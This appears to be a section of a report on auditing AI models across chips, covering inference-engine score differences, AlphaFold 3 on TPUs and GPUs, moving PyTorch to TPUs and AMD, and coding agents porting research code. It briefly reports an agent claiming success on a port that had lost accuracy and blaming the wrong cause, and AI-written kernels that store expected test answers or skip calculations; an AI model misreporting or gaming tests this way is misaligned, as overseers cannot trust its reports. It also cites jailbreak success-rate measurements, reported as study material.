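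Some differences remain after an auditor has corrected the defaults. Engines save time by storing the calculations for an opening that several prompts share, by launching groups of kernels together, and by using their own kernels to pick the most probable token. Switching off one such optimisation, or correcting how an engine broke ties, changed scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of hard science questions, by up to 3.54 points, or seven of its 198 questions. Some scores rose and others fell. Qwen3 30B's scores on this test ranged over 5.30 points. Ollama didn't cause this spread, since its score matched that of transformers exactly.

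Safety results can also vary between engines. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, the share of successful attacks on the DeepSeek model varied by 8.9 percentage points. Pape and colleagues did not trace the cause, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the defaults.

An auditor repeating any of these results would need the engine's name, version and settings more than a particular GPU. This information is often missing. The researchers identified 9,018 papers from major conferences in 2023–2025 that ran open language models. Of these, 2,257 offered no code, and only 820 of those named the engine.

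### One JAX program on TPUs, GPUs and an ordinary processor

In *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction*, Pazienza (2026) extended the comparison to Google's chips (TPUs), but with a different kind of model. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and the molecules that bind to them. For each input and seed (a number that fixes the program's random choices), it generates five candidate structures, scores its confidence in each, and ranks them. The program uses JAX, and Pazienza needed only seven extra lines of code to run it on TPUs.

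The main study used 60 proteins, each with a bound molecule, and five seeds for each, for a total of 300 predictions per chip. Inputs, weights, seeds and settings stayed the same. Pazienza also compiled and ran the program a second time on each accelerator to measure how much the results varied on the same chip. He registered the plan for the main study in advance and later added the A100, the H100 and a fuller test on an Intel processor. The processor comparisons cover 120 predictions each.

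| What changed | Predictions with a different top candidate |
|---|---|
| Second compilation, either TPU | 0% |
| Second compilation, L4 GPU | 7.3% |
| Second compilation, H100 GPU | 9.3% |
| Second compilation, A100 GPU | 10.0% |
| L4 to A100 | 12.0% |
| TPU v6e to Intel processor | 15.8% |
| TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 18.0% |
| L4 to Intel processor | 19.2% |
| TPU v6e to L4 | 20.7% |
| H100 to A100 | 20.7% |

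Changing the chip usually changed the top candidate in about one prediction in five. Staying with one manufacturer did not prevent this. XLA turned the same program into different instructions for the two TPU generations, even though both used the same compiler version. On the GPUs, recompiling alone changed some results, probably because XLA times several kernels while compiling and may choose a different one the next time. The difference between the L4 and the A100 was too small to distinguish from this effect.

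The top candidate changed so often because the top two were usually almost tied. The median gap between their scores was 0.0012, and moving from the v6e to the L4 typically shifted a score by about 0.0006. Between the two TPUs, the top candidate changed in 38.3% of the predictions with the narrowest gaps and 6.7% of those with the widest.

Most of these changes had little practical effect. When the top candidate changed, the bound molecule typically moved by less than 0.02 nanometres, a fraction of the width of an atom. Whether the prediction was correct differed between the TPUs in 3.7% of cases and between the v6e and the L4 in 3.3%. When Pazienza changed the seed, it differed in 9.7% of cases. All five accelerators had success rates between 70% and 71%.

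He then tried higher precision. AlphaFold 3 runs its main network, the trunk, in bfloat16. Elsewhere it uses 32-bit numbers, but the TPUs and GPUs round these before multiplying matrices unless the user asks for full precision. Asking for full precision alone left the difference between the v6e and the L4 unchanged, at 20.7% of predictions. Running the trunk in 32 bits alone gave 20.0%. With both changes, the two chips differed in only 0.3% of predictions, and no pair of the five accelerators differed in more than 2.0%. Either change alone leaves some of the coarse rounding in place, which would explain why both were needed. Together they took about 50% more time and did not make the predictions more accurate.

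This remedy works only if the developer uses it too, and a developer's published results will normally come from the default precision. Fuadi and colleagues found this problem with OLMoE. When they ran the model in 32 bits on both AMD and Nvidia chips, 98.4% of its answers were identical. Using 32 bits on only the AMD chip brought its answers no closer to those the Nvidia chip produced at default precision.

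The one-in-five rate should not be applied to language models, because AlphaFold 3 makes one choice among five candidates, while a language model chooses hundreds or thousands of tokens and builds on each choice. Each prediction also ran on a single chip, and Pazienza could not identify which operation caused the differences. But the study shows that a JAX program can move between TPUs and GPUs with very little work and keep nearly the same overall success rate.

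### How much of a gap the stack can explain

Suppose a developer reports a score of 84% on a test of a thousand or more questions, and an auditor gets 83% with the same weights, prompts and sampling settings. Differences in chips and software alone could explain the gap. The GSM8K scores of Llama 3.1 8B differed by up to 1.14 points between the engines other than Ollama. In Roig's comparison of Nvidia and AMD chips, scores differed by less than a point for seven of eight models. Smaller tests can produce larger gaps, such as the five points on GPQA Diamond.

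A gap of five or ten points on a large test needs another explanation. The auditor should first check the start token, the repetition penalty, the number format and the engine version. If these match, it becomes more likely that a kernel or compiler is faulty, as in Anthropic's top-k fault, or that the weights are different. None of these studies compared the same language model on GPUs and on TPUs or Trainium, so one point is only a reasonable guess for those chips.

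A model can get nearly the same total score in two setups but answer many questions differently. Ding (2026), in *JET*, ran Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on one Nvidia RTX 4090 through two software interfaces, first through CUDA and also through Vulkan, a graphics standard that works on many makes of chip. On the 14,042 multiple-choice questions in MMLU, the model got 11,595 right with CUDA and 11,601 with Vulkan, but it chose a different answer to 328 questions. In a stricter check on 570 questions, Ding used the same program file and changed only the interface, and 14 answers changed, about the same rate.

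*What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) compares a small model's output on two Nvidia GPUs of the same generation. The tokens differed in about 58% of the calls, but accuracy never differed by more than one point, and none of the nine conclusions that the researchers rechecked changed.

A comparison of individual answers also helps an auditor tell noise from a fault. Let b be the number of questions that only the developer's run got right, and c the number that only the auditor's run got right. The scores differ by b − c questions. If noise is the only cause, each of these questions is equally likely to fall on either side, and b − c will typically be no larger than about

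√(b + c).

In Ding's test, at most 328 questions changed between right and wrong, so noise could easily change the total number of right answers by up to 18. The actual difference was six, which gives no reason to think that either interface made the model worse. By contrast, the DeepSeek model's answers in Ollama differed from those in transformers on about 361 GSM8K questions, and the totals differed by 219, far more than the 19 or fewer that noise would typically produce.

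Statisticians call this kind of comparison McNemar's test. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) applies an exact version of the test to optimised models, and reports that the test can detect a fall in accuracy as small as 0.3%. An auditor who has only the two totals must treat them as separate samples. For Ding's test, chance alone could then easily explain a difference of about 64 questions, so a real fault would have to be more than three times as large to stand out.

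Individual answers also matter for safety tests. If a model complies with ten dangerous requests on the auditor's chip that it refused on the developer's, and refuses ten others that it had answered, its score stays the same. But the ten new answers might include the most harmful ones. To find the new answers, the auditor needs the developer's result for every question, which Pape and colleagues recommend publishing alongside the total score.

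## Moving PyTorch from Nvidia's chips to Google's and AMD's

To compare a model's answers on two makes of chip, an auditor first has to get the model running on both. Most researchers write their models and tools in PyTorch and test them on Nvidia GPUs, so the difficulty usually depends on how much of that code runs on other chips. Moving it to Google's TPUs was hard in 2023 but is much easier now. AMD's GPUs have been easier to move to than TPUs, because AMD closely copied the way programmers use Nvidia's.

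### What failed on TPUs in 2023

In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how well PyTorch, JAX and TensorFlow, an older Google framework, worked on different chips. They tested single functions because one failure in the middle of a whole program would hide everything after it. For each framework, they took the 20 most common functions in a large collection of Python code, plus five random functions from each tenth of the popularity ranking. After exclusions, 63 to 65 functions per framework remained. They ran the frameworks' own tests of these functions on an Nvidia T4 GPU and a TPU v3.

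| Framework | Functions that failed some or all tests on the GPU | On the TPU |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 22% | 29% |
| PyTorch | 8% | 44% |
| JAX | 2% | 3% |

On the TPU, 17% of the PyTorch functions failed completely and 27% failed some of their tests. Popular functions did no better than obscure ones, and 46% of the top 20 failed at least partly. Many operations had no TPU kernel, or none for certain inputs. More than 30% of PyTorch's failures involved number types, and about a fifth occurred because the TPU rounded too coarsely for the test.

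Mince and colleagues also timed the 43 PyTorch functions that had tests working on both chips. All were slower on the TPU, and 81.4% were more than ten times slower. Sorting with `torch.argsort` took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 milliseconds on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long, while a convolution, the main operation in many image models, took only 1.5 times as long. These ratios probably overstate the slowdown in real use because the tests were tiny, so fixed overhead such as compiling the code and moving data to and from the CPU could take up most of the time.

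JAX worked almost equally well on the GPU and the TPU, and 91.8% of its functions ran faster on the TPU. Google trains its Gemini models with JAX on TPUs, so an auditor who received Gemini's weights and code would be moving a JAX program to GPUs, which is much easier than moving a PyTorch program to TPUs. The auditor would still have to replace any kernels Google had written by hand for TPUs.

The benchmark is now mainly of historical interest. It used PyTorch 1.12, released in 2022, and an old generation of TPU. Google has since replaced the software that connected the two.

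### How PyTorch/XLA ran a model

That software was PyTorch/XLA, which Google introduced in 2020. On a GPU, PyTorch normally works eagerly, sending each operation to the chip as soon as the Python program reaches it. PyTorch/XLA worked lazily, recording operations in a graph and calculating nothing until the program needed a result. XLA then compiled the whole graph, and the TPU ran it.

A worked example from PyTorch (2022) lists three events that ended the recording: the program marked the end of a step, reached an operation XLA had no version of, or needed an actual number, for instance to decide which branch of an `if` statement to follow.

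Compiling is slow, so this design was worthwhile only when a program reused the same compiled graph many times. XLA fixed the size of every array when it compiled, so it had to compile again for each new input size. According to PyTorch's *Troubleshooting recompilations*, a loop that added 1 to inputs of every length from 1 to 1,000 would compile 1,000 graphs. Test prompts also vary in length, so an auditor running an evaluation would have had the same problem. The usual remedy is padding, which fills short inputs up to a standard size. Rounding every length up to a multiple of 128 would reduce the 1,000 graphs to eight, but a prompt of 130 tokens would then be padded to 256.

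When PyTorch/XLA reached an operation that XLA lacked, it ran the graph recorded so far and copied the results to the CPU. The CPU ran the missing operation, and PyTorch/XLA then started a new graph. The answer was normally still right, but the copying took time and the program gave no error. PyTorch's *Troubleshooting* told users to check a report of internal counters, where names beginning with `aten::` showed which operations had run on the CPU.

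PyTorch's own guide described recompilation as "hard to understand and debug from a normal python user POV", partly because calculations ran later than the lines of Python that specified them. Printing a tensor (an array of numbers) could also change how the program ran, since PyTorch first had to execute the graph of calculations that produced it. An auditor who printed the activations of each of a model's 80 layers could have broken one efficient graph into 80 pieces. To avoid this, users could wait until the end of a step and fetch all the values together.

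Recorded activations could also be misleading. PyTorch warned developers that a TPU tensor was always labelled with the number type specified in the program, even if the chip used another. With one setting switched on, a tensor labelled as 32-bit held bfloat16 numbers, which PyTorch/XLA converted back to 32 bits when it copied them to the CPU. An auditor could therefore save 32-bit activations with only eight significant binary digits each, and might mistake the rounding for a property of the model.

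### TorchTPU

Google announced the replacement, TorchTPU, on 7 April 2026. Its engineers had started working on it with Meta's PyTorch team in mid-2025. Lee Howes, one of the engineering leads, admitted in The Stack's *Switching off NVIDIA AI infra could be a lot easier* that accessing TPUs through PyTorch "has always been difficult".

TorchTPU treats the TPU as an ordinary PyTorch device. In a simple program, the user only has to change `model.to("cuda")` to `model.to("tpu")`. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes three eager modes. Debug Eager runs one operation at a time and waits for each to finish, which helps users find the operation that produced an invalid number or ran out of memory. Strict Eager also sends operations one at a time, but the CPU doesn't wait for them to finish, as is normal with a GPU. Fused Eager merges several operations before sending them to the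 TPU. For full speed, users can instead have PyTorch capture the model as a graph and compile it in advance.

van Greunen, Basile and Ko (2026), in *TorchTPU*, a set of conference slides, timed all four options on small models with a single TPU. A forward step computes the model's output, and a training step also computes gradients and updates the weights.

| Task | Debug | Strict | Fused | Compiled |
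|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, forward step | 0.31 s | 0.19 s | 0.10 s | 0.067 s |
| Llama 3.2 1B, training step | 3.4 s | 2.0 s | 1.4 s | 0.85 s |
| Gemma 3 270M, training step | 2.9 s | 0.64 s | 0.29 s | 0.047 s |

TorchTPU translates PyTorch's operations into StableHLO, the shared set of operations that XLA accepts, and XLA still compiles the program for the chip. The eager modes also use XLA, but they compile smaller pieces and keep them for reuse. In April, the developers still listed recompilation for new input sizes as an open problem. Even with an open TorchTPU, the final stage of compilation still depends on XLA's closed TPU backend.

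The slides also report an automatic test of 4,315 models from Hugging Face. Of these, 2,968 (68.8%) ran on both a CPU and a TPU. Another 289 used operations that TorchTPU lacked, and 19 ran into bugs in TorchTPU. The other 1,039 failed because of problems with the test scripts, the computers or the models themselves. Excluding those, about 91% of the models ran. Only 14 missing operations stopped all 289 models, so a small amount of work could fix many failures.

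Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, reports that by October TorchTPU supported about 450 of PyTorch's basic operations and had passed checks on the 5,000 most downloaded Hugging Face models, including DeepSeek, Qwen, Llama and Gemma. TorchTPU also works at scale, according to Google figures in 智东西's *谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家* (2026). Google tested training on up to 8,000 of its Ironwood TPUs. In a test with Qwen3-8B, the model's arithmetic used up to 52% of the chips' theoretical peak.

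TorchTPU was still in private beta in early September 2026. Google and Meta released the code on 20 October, and anyone can now install it with PyTorch's usual tools. *Google open-source TorchTPU, un back end PyTorch natif pour les TPU* (Human Coders News, 2026) describes version 0.2.0, so the software is probably still at an early stage, but some of Google Cloud's largest customers already use it in production. PyTorch announced in May that TorchTPU would replace PyTorch/XLA once it was public. An outside auditor no longer needs Google's permission to use the software, but still needs access to a TPU.

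### From CUDA to AMD

AMD's counterpart to CUDA is ROCm, a largely open-source platform. Programmers write kernels for it in HIP, a version of C++ whose functions mostly match CUDA's one for one. For example, the function that reserves memory is `cudaMalloc` in CUDA and `hipMalloc` in HIP. AMD supplies tools that make these substitutions automatically, and PyTorch's developers convert much of their own CUDA code this way when they build the AMD version. PyTorch also keeps the device name `cuda` on AMD's chips, so a line such as `model.to("cuda")` doesn't need to be changed to run on an AMD GPU.

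The conversion works less well for kernels that depend on details of the hardware. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, and AMD's main data-centre GPUs run them in groups of 64. This matters when each thread in a group holds one number and the kernel has to add them all up. A common method has each thread add the number held 16 places further on, then repeats this with distances of 8, 4, 2 and 1. The first thread then holds the sum of 32 numbers. In a group of 64, the same code leaves out half the numbers unless the programmer adds a step with a distance of 32. Without that step, the kernel would still compile and run, but it would return a plausible wrong number. Kernels that contain instructions in PTX, Nvidia's own instruction set, need rewriting by hand.

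Triton, OpenAI's kernel language, avoids some of these problems. The programmer describes what to do with a block of numbers, and the compiler divides the work among the threads. Triton's compiler can produce code for AMD's GPUs as well as Nvidia's, and PyTorch's standard compiler generates Triton kernels for both. The best block size still differs between chips, so a kernel tuned for one company's chips may be slow on the other's until someone retunes it.

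For ordinary PyTorch code, the results on AMD are good, as the tests by Wen and colleagues and by Roig showed.

TorchTPU bypasses both Triton and PyTorch's standard compiler (SemiAnalysis, *TorchTPU*, 2026), so developers have to rewrite Triton kernels to run them on TPUs. They can use either Pallas, Google's kernel language, or Helion, a newer one from PyTorch's developers that works on both GPUs and TPUs. Some audit tools include Triton kernels, such as OpenAI's published code for sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into parts that people can interpret more easily.

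### What Nvidia's licence prohibits

Unlike HIP, a translation layer leaves the CUDA program unchanged and translates its compiled code to run on another make of chip. ZLUDA, an open-source project that AMD funded for a time, works this way. The user doesn't need the program's source code, and this would help an auditor who had received only compiled kernels from a developer.

The CUDA licence's ban on decompiling programs to translate them for other chips is aimed at this approach. The clause does not cover source code that programmers wrote themselves, so they can convert their own kernels to HIP or use a compiler such as Spectral Compute's SCALE, which turns CUDA source code into programs for AMD's GPUs. It is less clear whether the clause applies to ZLUDA. That may depend on whether translating PTX counts as decompiling, whether the person doing it accepted the licence, and which country's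 law applies. European Union law, for example, gives users a limited right to decompile programs so that other software can work with them, and a contract can't remove that right.

Few auditors are likely to face the licence question. Those who have the developer's source code can convert it, and those who have only compiled kernels can run them on a rented Nvidia GPU. It matters more to an auditor who wants to check a closed kernel by running it on independent hardware.

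### One inference engine for several chips

An auditor who only needs a model's answers may not have to move any code. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, runs on chips from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Google, among others. Its developers reuse as much code as possible across these chips. The scheduler, which groups requests for processing, and many of the model definitions are largely the same on all of them. But each make of chip has its own kernels for attention and quantized weights, and its own code for passing data between chips.

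vLLM used to run on TPUs through TorchAX, which translated PyTorch operations into JAX. Developers sometimes had to rebuild features in JAX before a new model would work. With TorchTPU, vLLM and its rival SGLang can use their normal PyTorch model code, which SemiAnalysis expects will bring TPUs closer to supporting new models on the day of release. SemiAnalysis has used vLLM and TorchTPU to serve Qwen3.5 397B, a model far too large for a single chip, on Google's seventh-generation TPUs.

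This is enough for most black-box tests, and vLLM can also return token probabilities for grey-box tests. vLLM doesn't compute gradients, because its developers built it to serve models, not train them. Recording activations takes extra code and is easiest with the engine's compilation switched off. Auditors who need a model's internals generally load it with a library such as Hugging Face's transformers instead. They then have to keep two engines consistent, and Pape and colleagues showed how much default settings alone can change a score.

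### Debugging, gradients and activations

Google built TorchTPU for cloud customers, and AMD built its PyTorch support to sell GPUs. Both groups of customers also train models, which requires the gradients that auditors need. Simpson reports that TorchTPU supports the forward and backward passes of every core PyTorch operation that the major model designs require. Based on the April timings, 10,000 training steps with Llama 3.2 1B would take about 2.4 hours on one TPU in compiled mode and 9.4 hours in Debug Eager. That is manageable for a small model, but a frontier model has at least hundreds of times as many weights, and the auditor would have to spread it over many chips.

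Activations should also be easy to record. PyTorch lets users attach a function called a hook to any layer, and calls it with the layer's output each time the layer runs. Many interpretability tools use hooks. Since TorchTPU uses ordinary PyTorch tensors, hooks ought to work in its eager modes much as they do on a GPU, but the tests described above mostly checked whether models run and how fast. An auditor should first record the same activations on a CPU or GPU and check that they match the TPU's, within a tolerance for numerical noise.

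An auditor of a large model may want to save activations from one chip while the others keep running. PyTorch/XLA handled this badly because it was designed for every chip to run the same program. TorchTPU allows small differences between the programs, such as extra logging in one process. To make this safe, its developers had to compile the exchanges of data between chips separately, since otherwise the chips could wait for one another forever.

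Debug Eager runs operations separately, whereas a deployed model normally runs as a compiled graph in which XLA has merged many of them. An auditor who used only Debug Eager could therefore miss a compiler bug like Anthropic's top-k fault, which depended on the neighbouring operations.

Hooks and gradients work with the same PyTorch code on AMD's GPUs as on Nvidia's, but a fast attention kernel may support only the forward pass on AMD's.

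### Is lock-in fading?

There is a good case that moving PyTorch off Nvidia's chips is getting easier. In 2023, nearly half of a sample of PyTorch functions failed on Google's TPU, but by 2026 thousands of complete models ran on TPUs with very small changes. Amazon has done similar work for its Trainium chips. It is also contributing code to PyTorch's main project to separate features from Nvidia's chips, according to *谷歌开源 TorchTPU，挑战英伟达 AI 生态主导地位* (杨, 2026). Coding agents can do part of the remaining work, and Google has released a kit to help developers move their programs to TPUs and fix errors.

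杨 doubts that developers will abandon Nvidia in large numbers just because moving has become easier. Tuned kernels are one reason. Basile and colleagues point out that many models split attention into parts, called heads, that are 64 numbers wide, while current TPUs multiply matrices most efficiently at widths of 128 or 256. They suggest changing the model to suit the chip. A developer can do that before training, but an auditor can't, because the changed model would no longer be the one under audit. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many parts, can also cause trouble on TPUs, because some implementations create arrays whose sizes depend on the data. These arrays can force XLA to recompile.

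New model designs will keep creating this kind of work, because programmers usually write fast kernels for Nvidia's chips first. Lock-in could therefore fade for established designs and return with each new one.

Slow code is a smaller problem for an auditor than for a company with millions of users. If a test of 1,000 prompts takes three hours instead of one, the auditor pays for two more hours of computing and gets essentially the same result. Tests in which a model works as an agent for days are harder to run at a third of the speed. A missing kernel for a number format can be a bigger problem. If a developer releases weights in a 4-bit format that the auditor's chip can't handle, the auditor may have to convert them to another format. If the new format can represent every original value exactly, the conversion only uses more memory. Otherwise it changes the weights, and the auditor tests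 a slightly different model.

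## Ten research projects moved to TPUs by a coding agent

If an AI agent can port research code cheaply and correctly, an auditor who lacks the developer's kind of chip has a much smaller problem. Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026) tested this in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* by having Anthropic's Claude Code move ten PyTorch projects from an Nvidia GPU to a Google TPU and checking the results themselves. Most of the ports worked, and the agent cost between $2 and $23 per project. But about half of the failed attempts gave no error message, and in a follow-up test the agent reported success on a port that had lost accuracy.

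### How the study worked

The researchers collected 148 public projects with peer-reviewed papers from 2022 to 2026. Each project modified or fine-tuned an existing model, and at least one of its experiments fitted on a chip with 16 GB of memory. They left out famous methods because the agent might already have seen TPU versions of them. Only seven of the 148 projects included tests, so an agent usually couldn't check a port by running the project's own tests. The researchers drew ten projects from 67 that had no obvious obstacle, such as outdated dependencies, so the sample leans towards projects that are easy to move.

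For each project, a new Claude Code session running Claude Opus 5.5 received the paper, the code and instructions. The agent picked one experiment and ran the original code on an Nvidia L4 GPU as a reference. It then tried the unchanged code on a single TPU v5e chip and revised it until it worked, mostly using PyTorch/XLA, the predecessor of TorchTPU. Before each full run, the agent compared short runs on the two chips. If the results differed by more than a set amount, it had to ask a human.

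Sun and colleagues judged each port on five points:

- whether the experiment ran to the end
- how closely its numbers matched the GPU's
- whether the work really ran on the TPU, and not partly on the CPU
- whether the paper's main claim still held
- whether training was faster and cheaper than on the GPU.

They set no fixed threshold for numerical agreement, because no single tolerance distinguishes rounding differences from bugs in every project. If the original code had already failed to reproduce the paper's claim on the GPU, they counted a port as passing if it matched the GPU results.

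### Eight ports passed and two fell short

| Project and measure | Published | GPU | TPU | Human interventions | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MELoRA, accuracy | 90.93 | 89.46 | 88.73 | 0 | $6.89 |
| UniPELT, correlation × 100 | 87.10 | 86.58 | 86.15 | 1 | $5.44 |
| ZO-Bench, accuracy | 92.20 | 92.78 | 92.09 | 3 | $22.55 |
| BiLLM, perplexity (lower is better) | 69.97 | 77.08 | no result | 2 | $12.20 |
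| CoFi, accuracy | 82.60 | 82.60 | 79.17 | 3 | $16.96 |
| TDPO, accuracy | 67.33 | 57.03 | 57.42 | 5 | $13.97 |
| LM-Steer, share of positive texts | 57.26 | 27.95 | 29.41 | 3 | $15.65 |
| MEND, successful edits | 89.0 | 89.22 | 89.24 | 1 | $7.29 |
| Tip-Adapter, accuracy | 89.70 | 89.42 | 89.67 | 3 | $4.82 |
| LoRA+, accuracy | 86.50 | 86.53 | 86.54 | 3 | $2.00 |

Eight ports passed the check on the paper's claim, but the claim held in only five. In the other three, MELoRA, TDPO and LM-Steer, the original code also fell short of the claim on the GPU, and the ports reproduced the shortfall. TDPO's published figure comes from a much larger model. Three ports, MELoRA, TDPO and MEND, also trained faster and at lower cost than the original code.

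The port of BiLLM, a method for compressing a model's weights, never ran to completion. The agent made eight attempts, repeatedly predicted that the next one would run, and finally asked for help. The researchers had expected the project's linear algebra to be the main difficulty, but they predicted the main difficulty correctly in only three of eight projects.

CoFi, which shrinks a model by removing parts of it, finished. Its accuracy fell by 3.43 points, or 14 of the 408 sentence pairs in the test, because the TPU run produced a smaller model. The short runs had exposed two faults. The program was using outdated copies of some parameters, and the sigmoid, a standard function, was off by 66% for extreme inputs. A later comparison found the training loss within 0.29% of the GPU's when both runs learned from the same larger "teacher" model. Some of the final accuracy gap may therefore be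 chance, which a single run on each chip can't rule out.

The agent needed a median of 1.9 hours per project, and people stepped in 2.4 times on average. Of the 57 predictions it made before its attempts, 40 were too optimistic. Its final claims about the nine finished ports were never more favorable than the researchers' own verdicts.

### Failures without an error message

Of the 70 attempts, 53 failed, but ten of the 70 ran the original code, which had no support for TPUs. More worryingly, 26 of the failures raised no error.

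Half of these 26 involved PyTorch/XLA repeatedly recompiling the program or waiting for the CPU, which could make a training step tens of times slower. This wastes money but usually doesn't change the results. Faults in how the code interacted with other software libraries were rarer and more dangerous. In the MELoRA project, for example, the program did not reload the best saved version of the model before evaluating it. The run finished normally, and the researchers noticed the fault only when they compared the run with the GPU run.

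Fixed limits on the difference between two runs caught few such faults. The comparisons of short runs stopped the agent seven times, and six were false alarms. One stopped UniPELT because its training loss was 7.15% *lower* on the TPU. Another stopped LM-Steer because the share of its randomly generated texts that were positive differed by 2.8% between the chips. When the agent compared next-token probabilities instead, the two chips matched. An auditor checking a port can use the same method, because these probabilities don't depend on random sampling.

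### A clipping error on four chips

LoRA+ fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights. It improves on an older method, LoRA, and its paper reports 86.5% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for LoRA, on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. The port scored 86.54% on one TPU chip, compared with 86.53% on the GPU.

Sun and colleagues then had the agent run the same training on four chips. Each step still used 32 examples, now eight per chip, and the other settings stayed the same. The program finished without a warning and the agent reported success, but accuracy was only 84.89%, which means about 160 fewer right answers on MNLI's 9,815 questions.

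The likely cause is the order of two operations. At each training step, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that determines how far and in which direction to change each weight. An unusual set of examples can produce a huge gradient, so many programs clip it: if its length exceeds a limit, here 1, they shrink it to that length and keep its direction. For a gradient g of length ‖g‖,

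clip(g) = g / max(1, ‖g‖).

The GPU computed one gradient from all 32 examples and clipped it once. On the four chips, an old version of accelerate, a Hugging Face library, had no clipping code for TPUs. Each chip therefore clipped the gradient g₁, g₂, g₃ or g₄ of its own eight examples, and the chips averaged the results:

GPU: clip((g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 4)

Four TPU chips: (clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + clip(g₃) + clip(g₄)) / 4

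Clipping can make the two lines give very different answers. They would otherwise agree, since averaging the means of four equal groups gives the mean of the whole. For example, if a model has two weights, two chips might compute the gradient (3, 4) and the other two (3, −4). The average is (3, 0), which clipping shortens to (1, 0). If each chip clips first, the gradients become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), and their average is (0.6, 0), which is 40% smaller.

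Clipping on each chip before averaging can also change the gradient's direction. Suppose a model has one weight, and the four chips compute gradients of 4, −0.8, −0.8 and −0.8. The average is 0.4, which needs no clipping. If each chip clips first, the 4 becomes 1 and the average becomes −0.35, so the program moves the weight the wrong way. This is probably more harmful than the loss of size, because LoRA+ is normally used with the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels out a uniform shrinking of the gradients.

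Sun and colleagues call the clipping order a plausible explanation, but they don't report a four-chip run with the order corrected, which would test it. When they asked the agent about the gap, it cited the TPU's bfloat16 rounding as the cause, but the single-chip run had used the same rounding and matched the GPU. In this experiment, the agent didn't have to compare its results with the GPU's before the full run. A comparison after 500 of the 36,816 steps would have shown a gap of almost 19 points.

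### TorchTPU against the GPU

TorchTPU came out after the researchers had designed their study. They added a test of it with another LoRA+ experiment, which fine-tunes the small language model GPT-2.

| Hardware and software | Training time | Cost of one run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia L4 GPU | 3.68 hours | $3.14 | 81.39% |
| TPU v5e with PyTorch/XLA | 2.44 hours | $2.93 | 81.80% |
| TPU v5e with TorchTPU | 1.98 hours | $2.37 | 81.23% |

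With TorchTPU, training was 1.86 times faster and 25% cheaper than on the GPU. The agent changed none of the original files and added only 28 lines of executable code, but it had to fix two older libraries that didn't recognise the TPU and silently put the model on the CPU.

The port narrowly failed the check on the paper's claim because the researchers required the TPU's accuracy to exceed the GPU's. Even a perfect port would fail that test about half the time. The TPU answered about 16 fewer of the 9,815 questions correctly, and TorchTPU scored slightly higher than the GPU on MNLI's other test set, so there is little reason to suspect a fault.

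The saving won't apply to every project. Among the nine ports that finished in the main study, a full run cost between 0.47 and 3.6 times as much on the TPU as on the GPU.

All these projects also used models far smaller than a frontier model. The largest had 1.3 billion weights, and every main experiment fitted on one chip. The code was public, so the agent may have seen some of it in training. A frontier model's code is private and spreads the work over many chips, where errors like the one in clipping can arise. Sun and colleagues also ran each version with a single seed and consider differences below 1% indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

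### Agents that translate frameworks

The ten ports stayed in PyTorch. Translating a project into JAX is harder, because JAX is designed for pure functions, while PyTorch code typically uses objects that change as the program runs. *T2J-BENCH* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 63 such translations, each of a whole repository. It scored how closely the new program matched the original's numbers and behaviour, with PyTorch removed from the test machine so that no translation could call it. The best standard agent, using the older Claude Opus 5, scored 0.676 out of 1, while the researchers' own solutions scored 0.980.

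The agents did better when they had to keep running the original program and comparing it with their translation. This raised Claude Code's score from 0.649 to 0.723. With another agent, OpenCode, a second round of ordinary editing made 22 of the 63 translations worse, but a second round with these comparisons made only two worse.

*Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning* (Liang, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at Google. The system runs each part of the PyTorch program once and saves its weights, inputs and outputs in a file. The agent then has to write JAX code that reproduces the saved outputs. With this file and some worked examples, it translated ten of 11 neural-network modules correctly, against three of 11 when it had only instructions and error messages. Without the saved outputs, the agent sometimes produced code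 that compiled but was incorrect. Of ten whole repositories, four matched the original completely, but DETR, an object-detection model from Facebook's researchers, reached only 57%.

Companies already use such systems for their own code. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (Nikolov, Konrad and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's agents sped up the migration of its commercial models from TensorFlow to JAX by a factor of 6.4 to 8. None of these studies tested moving a program from TPUs to Nvidia GPUs, which an outside auditor of Google's models would more likely need to do.

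Reproducing a result is hard for agents even when they don't have to change the framework. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 recent machine-learning papers and time on Nvidia chips. The best agent reproduced 41% of the results that had code, data and weights available, and the best rate without code was 15%. The agents mostly used smaller open-weight models, so stronger models would probably do better. Failed attempts used on average only 29% of their computing allowance, so computing power wasn't the obstacle.

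### Agents that write kernels

Agents have made faster progress on kernels, the layer where Nvidia's lead has been hardest to match. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview got one model's prompt processing running on AMD's MI355X chips in about three days, writing almost all the kernels itself. Such work had previously taken up to 12 months. According to SemiAnalysis, Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, also used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD hardware. This work has a practical use, since AMD has announced that Anthropic will deploy up to two gigawatts of its chips.

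An auditor could use the same kind of agent to write a missing kernel for an open-weight model, but would have to test the kernel carefully. *CuTeGen*, a 2026 paper on AI-written kernels for Nvidia GPUs, warns that when AI models are used to write faster kernels, they often switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, and that such kernels may pass a test with a loose tolerance and still give worse outputs. *LLM4LLM* (2026) reports that some AI-written kernels store the expected test answers or skip the intended calculation. For this reason, *LLM4LLM* tested its kernels inside complete models.

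### What an auditor needs from the original chip

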